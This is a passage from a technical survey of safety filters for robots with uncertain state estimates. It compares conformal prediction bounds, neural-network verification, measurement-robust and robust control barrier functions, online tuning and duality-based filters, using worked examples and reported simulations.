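Dean and colleagues tested their filter with a learned camera model on a simulated Segway. A fixed virtual camera filmed it at 15 frames a second, and the model estimated the Segway's position and pitch angle from the images. They trained the model on 800 labelled images, taken over a grid of positions and angles. The labels came from a simulated inertial sensor whose random errors had a standard deviation of 0.1.

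The model used kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted combination of similarities to the training images. They chose its settings to minimise the average error on a random fifth of the data, then ran both filters from the same starting point, with ε = 0.2 for the robust one:

| Filter | Largest estimation error | Did the true state stay safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.183 | No |
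| Measurement-robust | 0.201 | Yes |

The ordinary filter failed even though its errors never exceeded 0.2, so a margin for errors of that size was clearly useful. The robust filter kept the Segway safe, but the largest error in that run was 0.001 above the assumed bound, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The excess probably mattered little, since the Lipschitz margin is usually larger than necessary, but a single run was enough to exceed the bound.

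The evidence for ε = 0.2 was the errors that the team measured on a validation set, so the bound is a kind of calibration maximum. Here too, the data-density bound doesn't justify the value, because it applies to simple averaging and not to kernel ridge regression. Even with simple averaging, 800 images might have been too few. For two estimated quantities, label noise of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives σ of about 0.75, so every state would need at least 15 training images nearby to bring the noise term alone below 0.2.

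The two runs used the same model and starting point, but their largest errors differed. The filters steered the Segway through different states, so the camera captured different images. A bound based on data collected under one controller may therefore not hold under another.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a set of measured errors into a bound with a stated probability of holding. It works for any distribution of errors and any type of estimator, as long as the errors come from data that wasn't used to train the estimator.

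Suppose the designer has k calibration errors and accepts a failure probability β. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and use the one in place

r = (k + 1)(1 − β), rounded up.

A new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all k + 1 errors, so the chance that it is no larger than the r-th calibration error is at least 1 − β. With 99 calibration errors and β = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error. At the same β, the bound is the largest error when there are 19, and with 18 or fewer, r is greater than k and the method gives no finite bound.

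The stated probability is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give a bound that is too small. With 19 calibration errors, there is a 38% chance that fewer than 95% of future errors will fall within the largest one. To be 95% sure that at least 95% will, the designer needs 59 calibration errors.

Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, used such a bound in a measurement-robust filter. The robot's true state is unknown, so they needed a bound that would hold at any state it might be in. They calibrated at each point on a grid of known states and took the largest of the resulting bounds. They then added an allowance for states between grid points, based on Lipschitz constants for the sensor and the network. This requires a simulator, or some other way to collect many noisy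 measurements at every grid point.

They tested the method on a simulated model car with a 64-ray laser scanner, driving along a corridor 1.5 m wide and around a corner. A neural network estimated the car's position and heading. With 12,500 calibration samples and β = 25%, the error bound was 0.34, and they set the filter to tolerate an error of 0.35. The car stayed safe in 93% of 100 runs, compared with 16% for the ordinary filter.

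The guarantee for these runs is much weaker than the 93% suggests. The 75% probability applies to one interval between measurements. Over m intervals, Yang and colleagues can guarantee a probability of only 0.75^m, which falls below 1% after 17 intervals. The difference between 0.35 and 0.34 has to cover the car's movement during an interval. At the car's top speed of about 1.4 m/s, an interval can last only 7 milliseconds, so a 30-second run contains over 4,000 of them. The car probably did so well because an error above the bound is usually harmless. It causes a collision only if it occurs near a wall, points in the unsafe direction and lasts long enough for the car to reach the wall.

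### The cost of a long run

Suppose a designer wants the error bound to hold for all of 1,000 measurements with 95% probability. At 15 images a second, that many measurements cover just over a minute. The usual tool is the union bound: the chance that the error bound fails for at least one measurement is at most the sum of the individual chances. The error bound may then fail for each measurement with a probability of at most 0.05/1,000, or 0.005%.

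The ranking rule gives a finite bound only if k + 1 is at least 1/β, which is 20,000 here, so the designer needs at least 19,999 calibration samples. With exactly that many, the bound is the largest error among them. Yang and colleagues' method would need this many samples at every grid point, and their product formula reduces the number only to about 19,500. The bound also grows as β shrinks, since rarer errors are usually larger. In their corridor, an error bound of 0.75 m would leave the car no room.

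In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) avoid the union bound by scoring each complete run by its largest error. Conformal prediction on these scores simultaneously bounds the errors at all sampling times in a new run. At the 95% level, this takes at least 19 runs. The errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, so the bound holds even if a camera stays wrong for many frames in a row.

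One calibration used 500 simulated runs of a double integrator avoiding round obstacles, with noisy position measurements. The 476th smallest score gave a bound of 0.0742. A separate limit on how fast the error can grow covered the time between samples. The guarantee applies only to runs of the calibrated length, 5 seconds. A robot that works all day needs either very long calibration runs or a new allowance for failure every 5 seconds. Calibration also requires access to the true state.

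### When the controller changes the errors

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration data and the new data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their statistics. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this assumption, but a new controller can violate it by taking the machine to different states.

For example, suppose a wall is at 2 m, and a careful driver collects the calibration data without taking the robot within 1 m of it. The camera is accurate to 10 cm in that data, so the designer sets ε = 0.1 m. The filter then lets the robot approach until its estimated position is 1.9 m. But at close range the wall fills the image, and the position estimate is 30 cm too low. An estimate of 1.9 m then corresponds to a true position of 2.2 m, which is past the wall. The designer calculated the bound correctly for the calibration images, but they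 didn't include the close-range images the camera sees when the filter is in use.

Collecting the data with the filter running doesn't immediately solve this, because the filter's behaviour depends on the bound, and the bound depends on the errors that occur under the filter. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how bad the results can be. In that example, the filter knows the true state and the error is in the model of the machine's motion, but the circular dependence is the same.

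In their example, the designer's model is ẋ = u, but the true dynamics are ẋ = −(1 + x)u. Safety requires x ≥ 0. Every calibration run starts between 0 and 1 and stays safe, because the constant input u = −0.3 moves the machine away from the boundary. With β = 10% and 2-second runs, conformal prediction gives a bound of about 1.34 on the model error. In the model, a negative input moves the machine towards the boundary, so the filter replaces it with a positive one, which actually drives the machine across the boundary. With the barrier rate they chose, a filtered run from a random starting point is unsafe with probability 1.

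One solution is to recalibrate in stages. The designer collects data with the current margin and calculates a new conformal bound from it. The next margin is that bound plus an allowance for how much the errors could change when the margin does. Suppose the current margin is 0.40, the new bound is 0.30, and any change in the margin changes the errors by at most a fifth as much. The next margin is then about 0.317, because lowering the margin by 0.083 could raise the errors by up to 0.017. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, a 2025 paper on robots that share space with others, uses the same idea for planned paths.

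This needs a proven limit on how sensitive the errors are to the controller. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive one from Lipschitz constants, but it grows exponentially with the length of the run. They show that the margins settle close to a stable value if the sensitivity is below one third. For a camera, the designer would also have to know how quickly the estimation error can change as the robot's state changes, which again requires Lipschitz constants for images that are difficult to find.

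Jahanshahi and Chen also collected data with their filter running and repeated the calibration until the bound stopped changing. In their test, however, the input affected the machine and the estimator equally, so it cancelled out of the error, and changing the filter couldn't change the error distribution. The test therefore doesn't show whether repeated calibration works when the filter does affect the error distribution. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for object detectors with a calibration method designed to stay valid when the robot visits different states.

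Even when exchangeability holds, a single bound for all images can be unnecessarily large for some of them. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, a 2026 paper on robots that follow one another by camera, points out that errors grow towards the edge of the camera's view. It calibrates separately for different regions, so a robot near the centre of the image doesn't need the margin for one near the edge. Each region needs at least 19 calibration samples of its own at the 95% level.

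Conformal prediction can also give a list of possible states instead of a distance. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) does this for a vision system that guides aircraft on taxiways, and restricts the available actions based on the listed states.

### Verifying the network

Neural-network verification calculates limits on a network's output that hold for every input in a given set. The calculation is simple for a network that only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. If each pixel can change by up to 0.021 and the sizes of the weights add up to 20, the output can change by at most 0.42. Real networks also apply curved or bent functions between layers. Verification tools can enclose each of these functions between straight lines and carry the resulting limits through the network. The final range may be wider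 than necessary, but it includes every possible output.

In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) use verification while the machine is running to protect it from an attacker who alters its sensor data. They assume that the attacker can change each pixel or sensor reading by no more than a fixed amount, so the unaltered image must lie within that amount of the one the machine received. Verification gives the lowest and highest estimates that the network could produce from any image in this range.

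This isn't yet a bound on the true state, because the network can be wrong about an unaltered image too. GUARDIAN therefore widens the range by a second term, e_x̂:

lowest output − e_x̂ ≤ x ≤ highest output + e_x̂.

The verification tool proves only how far the network's output can move, which doesn't bound its error. For example, if a network reports a position of zero for every image, its output never moves, so the verified range has no width and e_x̂ has to cover the entire error. Rober, Rose and How assume that the designer can determine and verify e_x̂ during calibration after training, so the designer still has to bound the network's error on ordinary images.

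Verification does give a bound that adapts to each measurement, which the MR-CBF definition allows. One of the GUARDIAN examples has a sensor with the exact decoder x = 4/(1 + e^(−4y)) − 3, so e_x̂ is zero and all of the error comes from changes to the reading y. If y can be off by 0.1, the effect depends strongly on the state:

| Estimated state | Possible true states | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
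| 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 0 | −0.33 to 0.27 | 0.33 |
| −0.95 | −1.35 to −0.56 | 0.40 |

A fixed bound would have to assume an error of about 0.4 everywhere, even at 0.95, where the estimate is almost exact.

They also tested a network that estimated an aircraft's position on a runway from simulated images of 8 by 16 pixels. The aircraft had to stay within 10 m of the centre line. Without a filter, changing each pixel by up to 0.021 was enough to steer it off the runway, but GUARDIAN kept it on. The range of possible states widened suddenly on one stretch of the runway, where the network was more sensitive to small changes. Each update, including the filter's calculation, took about 32 milliseconds.

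The verified set includes every combination of small pixel changes, even ones that no camera would produce. But it leaves out many ordinary changes, such as shadows, glare or fresh paint, which can alter a few pixels by much more than 0.021. If the camera shifts slightly on its mount, pixels along the edge of the runway may change from dark to light. Night and fog change almost the whole image. An attacker who paints a false line on the runway changes the scene rather than the image data, so the verified range could be narrow and the estimate still badly wrong. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) deals with measurements unlike the training data, for which the fixed error bound that an MR-CBF assumes may not hold.

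A designer could use conformal prediction to set e_x̂ and verification to cover the attack. The combined bound would hold with the conformal probability, as long as the attacker stayed within the assumed limit. But an attack also changes where the aircraft goes, and therefore which runway images its camera captures. Even before the attacker alters those images, the errors on them may no longer be exchangeable with the calibration data.

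## What is still guaranteed when the true error exceeds the bound?

The MR-CBF theorem guarantees safety only while the estimation error stays within ε. If the error exceeds ε, even briefly, the guarantee no longer applies. The true state may stay safe, cross the boundary by a few centimetres, or leave the safe set and never return. The outcome depends on the machine's dynamics and the strength of its motors.

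### How far past the boundary?

Suppose the filter for the robot at the wall assumes an error of at most 0.4 m, but the position estimate always reads 0.6 m short. The filter enforces u ≤ 2 − x̂ − 0.4. Since x̂ = x − 0.6, this is equivalent to u ≤ 2.2 − x, and the robot stops at 2.2 m. It overruns by 0.2 m, the amount by which the true error exceeds the assumed bound.

Exceeding the bound briefly does less harm. If the robot has stopped at the wall and the error rises from 0.4 m to 0.6 m for one second, the robot goes 13 cm too far and backs away once the error falls again.

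The proof of the MR-CBF theorem shows when an overrun stays small. Write η for the amount by which the error exceeds ε. The filter has subtracted enough to cover only ε, so at the true state

ḣ ≥ −α(h) − η(𝔏_{L_f h} + 𝔏_{α∘h} + 𝔏_{L_g h}‖u‖).

This has the same form as the inequality for a slack variable, so the same limit applies. If α(h) = kh and the whole η term never exceeds s̄, h can't fall below −s̄/k. By this reasoning, the error of 0.201 in the simulated camera test, where Dean and colleagues had assumed a bound of 0.2, may have reduced safety only slightly. But beyond the theorem's assumptions, the argument requires that the Lipschitz constants also hold outside the safe set, that the inputs stay bounded, and that the filter can still find a permitted command at the estimates that arise there.

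The system ẋ = x + u, with the same h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h as before, shows how much the motor's limit matters. An MR-CBF filter with ε = 0.1 applies the smallest input that satisfies its condition. The state starts at 0.5, and the estimate is always too low. If the motor has a limit and the condition requires more, the motor applies the largest input it can.

| Estimate reads too low by | Strongest available push | Where the state ends up |
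|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Unlimited | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | Unlimited | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 1 | Runs away |

An error twice the assumed size does no harm here, because the Lipschitz margin is larger than necessary. With an error three times the assumed size, the state crosses the boundary at x = 1, and what happens next depends on the motor's strength. Beyond the boundary, the outward drift is stronger than 1, so the weaker motor can't stop the state even at full force.

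### A run that starts outside the safe set

Nanayakkara and colleagues give an example in which the state diverges even though the input has no limit. It uses the system ẋ = x(x² − 1.05²) + (1 − x²)u, again with the safe set from −1 to 1. They started the state at x = 1.3 and compared an MR-CBF with their own robust CBF (R-CBF), whose margin depends on two tuning parameters instead of an error bound. Each filter applied the smallest input that satisfied its condition. Beyond a certain level of error, the state grew without bound under the MR-CBF but stayed in a bounded region under the R-CBF.

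Beyond x = 1.05, the outward drift grows like x³, while the effect of each unit of input grows only like x², so the input needed to hold the state in place grows roughly in proportion to x. The MR-CBF filter supplies an input roughly in proportion to x̂. If the estimate is always too low by e, the input falls short by about e, and the effect of this shortfall grows like ex². The filter's margin doesn't grow fast enough to cover it, because its Lipschitz constants describe the safe set, where the functions are much flatter.

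For example, suppose α(h) = h and ε = 0.015, which is just under this system's feasibility threshold of about 0.018. If the estimate is 0.40 too low, the state moves out from 1.3 and comes to rest near 1.5, but if the estimate is 0.42 too low, the state never stops.

The R-CBF adds an input that grows like x³, so it eventually exceeds any constant shortfall. With the parameters that Nanayakkara and colleagues used, the state still comes to rest, near 1.54 for an error of 0.42 and near 2.4 for an error of 1, but both positions are far from safe.

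This test is limited evidence against MR-CBFs because the run starts outside the safe set. The MR-CBF theorem covers only runs that start inside, so it does not cover this one at any level of error. A run that starts inside could not fail this way. At x = 1 the input has no effect and the drift is −0.1025, so the state can't cross the boundary, however wrong the estimate is. The same holds at x = −1. The example does show that an MR-CBF may not bring a machine back to the safe set after a shove or some other fault has pushed it out.

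### Input-to-state safety

The R-CBF builds on input-to-state safety (ISSf), an older idea for machines whose motors deliver k(x) + d when the controller commands k(x), where d is an unknown disturbance. In *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, Kolathaya and Ames (2018) call a safe set ISSf if some larger set is forward invariant, where the enlargement depends on the largest disturbance and shrinks to zero with it. A small disturbance can then cause only a small violation. *Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions* (2020) defines the same property for measurement errors.

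A controller that satisfies the ordinary barrier condition may not have this property. Kolathaya and Ames give the example ẋ = −x + x²u, where the state must not exceed 2. With no input, the state decays from 2 towards zero, which is safe. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the input when the state is at 2, the state moves outward at a rate of 2 and accelerates without limit. Any constant disturbance above 0.5 is enough to make the state grow without limit from there.

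Their remedy is to add L_g h, which is −x² here, to the command. With h = 2 − x, the margin then changes at the rate

ḣ = x + x⁴ − x²d ≥ x − d²/4,

because x⁴ − x²d + d²/4 is a perfect square. The state can't pass 2 + d²/4, which is 2.25 for a disturbance of 1. The same method works for other systems. A disturbance can lower ḣ by at most ‖L_g h‖‖d‖, while the added command raises it by ‖L_g h‖². Where ‖L_g h‖ is large, the square outweighs the disturbance, and where it is small, the disturbance hardly affects safety.

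Kolathaya and Ames observe that engineers commonly leave a buffer for such errors, but had no way to calculate how large it should be. Input-to-state safety lets them calculate it. If disturbances can push a robot at most 20 cm past the boundary, the designer can place the boundary 20 cm before the wall. For large disturbances, the enlarged set in which the robot is guaranteed to stay may be so big that the guarantee is of little use.

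### Treating a wrong estimate as a wrong command

Nanayakkara and colleagues apply this idea to estimation error by defining the disturbance as the difference between the actual and ideal commands, d = k(x̂) − k(x). A wrong estimate affects the machine only through the command, since the drift depends only on the true state.

Their R-CBF condition requires the controller to satisfy

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)k(x) + α(h(x)) ≥ γ₁‖L_g h(x)‖ + γ₂‖L_g h(x)‖²

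at every state x, with positive constants γ₁ and γ₂ that the designer chooses. The machine can evaluate this only at x̂. But because the controller satisfies the condition everywhere, k(x) satisfies it at the true state, even though the machine never computes k(x). Write y for ‖L_g h(x)‖. The true margin then obeys

ḣ ≥ −α(h) + γ₁y + γ₂y² − y‖d‖.

If ‖d‖ is at most γ₁, the γ₁ term cancels the disturbance and the ordinary barrier condition holds. If ‖d‖ is larger, the sum of the last three terms reaches its minimum of −(‖d‖ − γ₁)²/(4γ₂) at y = (‖d‖ − γ₁)/(2γ₂).

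It remains to connect the disturbance to the estimation error. If the controller has a Lipschitz constant 𝔏_k, then ‖d‖ is at most 𝔏_k‖e‖, which gives two guarantees:

- While ‖e‖ ≤ γ₁/𝔏_k, the original safe set is forward invariant.
- For larger errors, the state stays in an enlarged set. With α(h) = h, this is the set where h ≥ −(𝔏_k‖e‖ − γ₁)²/(4γ₂).

In both cases, a state that starts outside the set converges to it, so an R-CBF also guarantees recovery. The γ₁ term protects the original set exactly. With γ₂ alone, the condition becomes an ISSf condition, and any error generally enlarges the guaranteed set.

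The added terms don't contain the input, so the filter remains a quadratic program. They also vanish where L_g h is zero, the only place where an ordinary barrier function relies on the drift alone. Any control barrier function is therefore also an R-CBF if the inputs are unbounded. Nanayakkara and colleagues show that the same condition covers actuator disturbances, which use up part of the same allowance.

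For the robot at the wall, ‖L_g h‖ is 1 and the condition becomes u ≤ 2 − x̂ − (γ₁ + γ₂). With γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2, this is exactly the MR-CBF filter with ε = 0.4. The controller's Lipschitz constant is 1, so the R-CBF theorem gives these limits when the estimate reads short:

| True error (m) | Where the robot stops (m) | Furthest point the R-CBF theorem allows (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.05 |
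| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.45 |

Both theorems apply to this robot running the same software. The MR-CBF theorem guarantees that the robot won't pass the wall for errors up to 0.4 m, and guarantees nothing for larger errors. The R-CBF theorem guarantees this only for errors up to 0.2 m, but for every larger error it bounds how far past the wall the robot can go.

The designer's split of 0.4 between the two parameters affects what the theorem can prove, but not how this robot behaves. With γ₁ = 0.39 and γ₂ = 0.01, the guarantee for the original set holds for errors up to 0.39 m. For an error of 0.6 m, however, the theorem allows an overrun of 1.1 m, although the robot still stops at 2.2 m.

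### Choosing γ₁ and γ₂

Most machines have no controller with a single Lipschitz constant that holds everywhere. For these, Nanayakkara and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for compact (closed and bounded) sets. The designer picks a compact enlargement of the safe set, and the theorem gives two error thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the original safe set is invariant. Between the two, some enlarged set within the chosen one is invariant. Above the higher threshold, the theorem guarantees nothing. In their introduction, Nanayakkara and colleagues promise bounded motion at any level of uncertainty, which is more than this theorem proves.

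Tan and colleagues point out that the thresholds are difficult to calculate because they depend on how much the command can change within the error ball, anywhere in the enlarged set. That change depends on γ₁ and γ₂. Larger values add protection but can make the command more sensitive to the estimate, so the same estimation error produces a larger disturbance. Increasing them past some point therefore lowers the threshold.

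This happens in the system ẋ = x + u. With γ₂ = 0.1 and the smallest permitted push, the controller's sensitivity has an explicit formula:

| γ₁ | 𝔏_k | Error up to which the theorem protects the original set | Error up to which the filter really protects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 9.2 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 37 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 133 | 0.06 | 0.93 |

The last column comes from checking whether the push at the boundary is strong enough for every estimate within the given error. Its values keep rising because a larger γ₁ makes the filter push earlier and harder, whereas the guaranteed error peaks at about 0.16 and then shrinks. In this example, the decline therefore comes from a weakness in the proof, not in the filter. The sensitivity that causes it is still a practical problem, because at γ₁ = 8 an error of 0.01 can change the command by as much as 1.3, and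 a motor with any delay would have trouble following that change.

Input limits cause a more basic problem. At x = 1, the R-CBF condition for this system requires a push of at least 1 + γ₁ + 2γ₂. A motor with a maximum push of 1 can satisfy the ordinary condition throughout the safe set, but it can't satisfy the R-CBF condition for any positive γ₁ and γ₂. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest starting with small values and raising them gradually until the filter is robust enough, without making it too sensitive or reaching the input limits. Tan and colleagues object that it is still unclear how to choose the values systematically, even when the designer knows exactly which states are possible.

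### Simulations with misleading estimates

Nanayakkara and colleagues tested R-CBFs in the same simulation of a wheeled robot in a corridor in which the ordinary filter failed at an error level of 0.1. The robot's intended path went 2 units to each side of the centre line, twice as far as the corridor extends. They shifted each of the four components of the estimate (two positions, heading and speed) towards zero by up to the chosen error level, and ran each simulation for 10 seconds.

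At an error level of 0.25, the robot left the corridor under the ordinary filter (γ₁ = γ₂ = 0). It also left under the ISSf version (γ₁ = 0, γ₂ = 1), but by a smaller distance. Larger values of both parameters kept it inside. Across all the error levels tested, the ISSf version failed at 0.1 and above, though its violations grew more slowly than the ordinary filter's. R-CBFs with both parameters positive kept the robot in the original set up to an error threshold that depended on the parameter values.

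This protection can greatly reduce performance. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and an error level of only 0.1, the robot stayed near the centre line and barely followed its path. An R-CBF doesn't adjust to the size of the error, so it is just as cautious with a good estimate as with a bad one.

Nanayakkara and colleagues also simulated a Segway that had to limit its lean and tipping rate. It started with a lean of 0.5 rad under a balancing controller that was unsafe by itself. They shifted the estimated lean and tipping rate towards upright by a combined 0.2, and shifted the position and speed by 0.2 each. The ordinary filter let the true state leave the safe set, but the R-CBF with γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 kept it inside. Without the γ₁ term, the Segway left the original set even for small errors.

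The compact-set theorem doesn't cover either simulation, because neither safe set limits how far the machine can travel. Tan and colleagues, who repeated the Segway comparison, note that its γ values were tuned for the level of error in the test. Rober and colleagues later found that R-CBFs with fixed values allowed more collisions as the error grew.

### What each guarantee is worth

The advantage of the MR-CBF is that its guarantee covers the set the designer cares about, for an error the designer can state in advance. A designer who trusts the bound and finds that the filter always has a permitted command can say before the machine moves that it won't cross the boundary. With the R-CBF, the designer usually can't say this without a difficult calculation of its threshold.

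The R-CBF handles a mistake in the bound better. It has a permitted command for any valid barrier function when inputs are unlimited, it brings the machine back when it is outside the safe set, and its guarantee weakens gradually as the error grows. Nanayakkara and colleagues add that the filter can run without any error bound, which is true, but the guarantee still needs one. Without a bound, an engineer can't tell whether the original set is safe, whether only an enlarged one is, or how large that enlarged set is.

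The value of an enlarged set also depends on what lies beyond the boundary. A car can usually drift 10 cm over a lane marking without harm, but a robot that drifts 10 cm over the edge of a platform may fall. The robot's designer therefore has to move the boundary inward by the largest possible enlargement, which again requires an error bound and reduces the usable space, as the MR-CBF's margin does.

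### Tuning the margin while the robot drives

The wheeled robot that stayed near its centre line was cautious because its γ values were fixed. Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, adjust the values continuously instead. They write the second term as γ₂²‖L_g h‖², so the enlargement depends on

φ = max(σ − γ₁, 0)/(2γ₂),

where σ is the most that the command can change within the error ball. If φ is zero, the original safe set has a guarantee. With α(h) = kh, the enlarged set is otherwise the one where h ≥ −φ²/k.

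At each control step, the software samples states from the ball around the current estimate and calculates the filter's command at each one. It approximates σ by the largest difference between these commands and the command at the estimate. It repeats this for a grid of γ₁ and γ₂ values and uses the pair with the smallest φ.

This makes the filter less cautious where the estimate is good, but the R-CBF no longer works without an error bound, because the software needs the radius of the ball. The guarantee also becomes approximate. A finite sample can miss the state where the command changes most, and a σ that is too low makes the predicted enlargement too small. The software also checks only states near the current estimate, while the theorem uses the largest change anywhere in the enlarged set.

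Daş and colleagues first simulated a tracked robot following a winding path around two obstacles, with position errors of up to 5 cm in one direction and 10 cm in the other. They compared online tuning with fixed values and with values that shrink as h grows, so that the filter relaxes far from the boundary. All three kept the robot safe. They measured performance by how long the filter kept the robot more than a set distance from its intended path, which was 26.9 seconds with online tuning, 30.5 with fixed values and 25.3 with values that depended on h.

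The hardware experiment used a tracked robot on a raised concrete platform. A camera and an inertial sensor estimated its position, and the estimator's 95% confidence interval supplied the changing error bound. The robot searched an 80 by 80 grid of parameter values at every step. The whole calculation took about 13 ms, within the 20 ms available at 50 updates a second.

| Filter | Time away from the intended path (s) | Outcome |
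|---|---|---|
| R-CBF, tuned online | 16.6 | Safe |
| R-CBF, fixed at γ₁ = 1.0, γ₂ = 0.2 | 35.8 | Safe |
| R-CBF, values depending on h | 26.3 | Crossed the boundary |
| Same filter with γ₁ = γ₂ = 0 | 26.0 | Fell off the platform and tipped over |
| Ordinary filter | 34.2 | Stuck at the first obstacle |

The ordinary filter got stuck because its barrier condition involved only the robot's speed, not because of estimation error. It therefore couldn't steer around the obstacle to stay safe, whereas the R-CBF filters used a modified barrier function that included steering.

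The filter whose values depended on h is the most relevant to a wrong error bound. It had performed well in simulation, where the errors stayed within fixed limits. On the platform, the uncertainty changed over time, and the filter could not respond because its values depended only on how close the robot seemed to be to the boundary. Online tuning responded to the reported uncertainty, but it cannot respond to errors that the estimator does not report, which may include a constant bias. The paper also gives only one time for each filter, which is too little to show how often online tuning would fail.

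The online-tuned R-CBF failed in a test by another group. In the GUARDIAN paper, Rober and colleagues compared the filters on their example with the decoder x = 4/(1 + e^(−4y)) − 3, whose estimates are least reliable near the lower boundary at −1. They shifted every reading by 0.1 so that the true state was always at the lowest position consistent with the measurement. The MR-CBF and the fixed R-CBF stayed safe but were cautious. The online-tuned R-CBF came closer to its target but crossed the lower boundary.

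They then doubled the shift to 0.2, which can make the estimate wrong by about 0.77 near the lower end. Both kinds of R-CBF now failed to keep the system in the original set, which their theorems allow when the error exceeds the threshold. The MR-CBF failed because its error bound, though correct throughout, had become too large for its condition to be met, and the optimisation returned no command.

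## Can the same error be covered with less caution?

An MR-CBF can rule out every command even when a safe one exists, because it adds up worst cases from different states. Some newer filters check all the possible states together, which keeps the guarantee. Others give up part of the guarantee so the machine can move faster, or vary the margin from place to place.

### Keeping the two terms together

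At any possible state x, the barrier condition depends on only two quantities: the effect of the input, G = L_g h(x), and the slack without any input, S = L_f h(x) + α(h(x)). An input u satisfies the condition there if Gu + S ≥ 0. With a single input, we can plot each possible state as a point, with G on the horizontal axis and S on the vertical axis. Each input u corresponds to a line through the origin with slope −u. The input is safe for every possible state if all the points lie on or above that line.

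In the earlier example, u = 2 was safe although the MR-CBF condition had no solution. The system's possible states form a curve that falls from (−0.185, 0.459) to (0.215, −0.103), and the line for u = 2, which has slope −2, passes below all of it. The MR-CBF condition in effect replaces this curve with a rectangle centred on the estimate's point, (0, 0.205). The rectangle extends about 0.34 below its centre, so it includes points directly below the origin, and no input gives a line that passes below those points.

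The duality filter of Tan and colleagues uses the curve's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of points on the curve, so if Gu + S is nonnegative everywhere on the curve, it is also nonnegative throughout the hull. Because the hull also contains the curve, replacing the curve with its hull doesn't change which inputs are permitted.

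The hull also helps to show when a safe input exists. If inputs are unlimited, one exists as long as the hull doesn't touch the vertical axis at or below the origin. A point there represents a mixture of possible states in which the input's effects cancel out and the drift provides no positive slack.

### How duality makes the problem solvable

The filter needs an input u for which the lowest value of Gu + S over the hull is at least zero. Finding that lowest value for a fixed u is itself an optimisation problem. Because the filter also has to choose u, it would have to solve one optimisation problem inside another.

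Duality avoids this when the hull is a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Each face gives a linear inequality c_i·(G, S) ≤ d_i. Suppose the filter finds nonnegative weights λ_i, one for each face, such that

Σλ_i c_i = −(u, 1) and Σλ_i d_i ≤ 0.

Multiplying each face's inequality by its weight and adding the results gives −(Gu + S) ≤ 0 at every point in the polytope, so u is safe for every possible state. The duality theorem for linear programs guarantees that such weights exist for every safe u, so the filter can search for u and the weights together. All the constraints are linear in these unknowns, so the problem is again a quadratic program.

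Checking every corner of the polytope would also work, but a polytope can have many more corners than faces. With four inputs, the points (G, S) have five coordinates, and a five-dimensional box has 32 corners but only 10 faces.

If the hull is an ellipsoid, Tan and colleagues get a semidefinite program, a convex problem that usually takes longer to solve. The same constraint can also be written as a second-order cone constraint, like the MR-CBF's.

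Most hulls are neither polytopes nor ellipsoids, so the filter has to enclose each one in a polytope or an ellipsoid, and this is the only step that adds caution. For a double integrator, Tan and colleagues calculated how far the curve's two-dimensional equivalent extends in 16 directions and used the resulting polygon. A polygon with 16 equal sides drawn around a circle would extend past it by at most 2% of the radius.

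On this system, the MR-CBF had no solution at larger errors. An R-CBF with large γ values required large inputs and kept the system deep inside the safe set, while small values let the system leave the set. The duality filter let the system use more of the safe set without crossing the boundary.

The second test used a simulated Segway with an 8-volt motor limit and a state estimate that made it seem more upright than it was. The duality filter kept the true state safe at every error level shown. The researchers built the ellipsoid from 1,000 sampled states, so it can miss points from states that weren't sampled, just as a Lipschitz constant estimated from samples can be too low. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to this test.

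### When an obstacle has two sides

If a robot can't tell which side of a pillar's centre it is on, there may be no swerve that is safe in both cases. Braking helps in both, so a filter that must cover every possible state may slow the robot down instead of steering around the pillar. In the hull, the steering effects cancel out in some mixture of states, so the robot must be slow enough, or far enough away, for the drift to be safe by itself.

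Tan and colleagues leave open how to ensure that a permitted input continues to exist as the machine moves. For systems with one unlimited input, Nanayakkara and colleagues propose solving this by committing early to one side of the obstacle. Their recursive CBF adds a second barrier function that keeps L_g h above a small positive number (or below a negative one), so the input direction that increases h never changes.

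They tested this on the linear system that had moved into a region with no safe input under the duality filter. The unsafe region is an ellipse, and L_g h = 2x₂ − x₁/2, where x₁ is position and x₂ is speed. The second barrier is h₂ = L_g h − 0.1. A positive input always raises h₂ and also raises h wherever h₂ ≥ 0, so a large enough input satisfies both conditions. With random errors of up to 0.5 in each component, the simulated system avoided both the ellipse and the region with no safe input.

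This solution gives up some of the safe set and may require large inputs. When L_g h is only 0.1, correcting a shortfall of 1 in the barrier condition takes an input of 10. The simulation also chose the side using the true starting state, whereas a real machine would have to choose it using an uncertain estimate. For the system ẋ = x + u, whose state has to stay between −1 and 1, committing to one side of zero doesn't help, because it leaves a smaller interval with the same conflict between its two ends.

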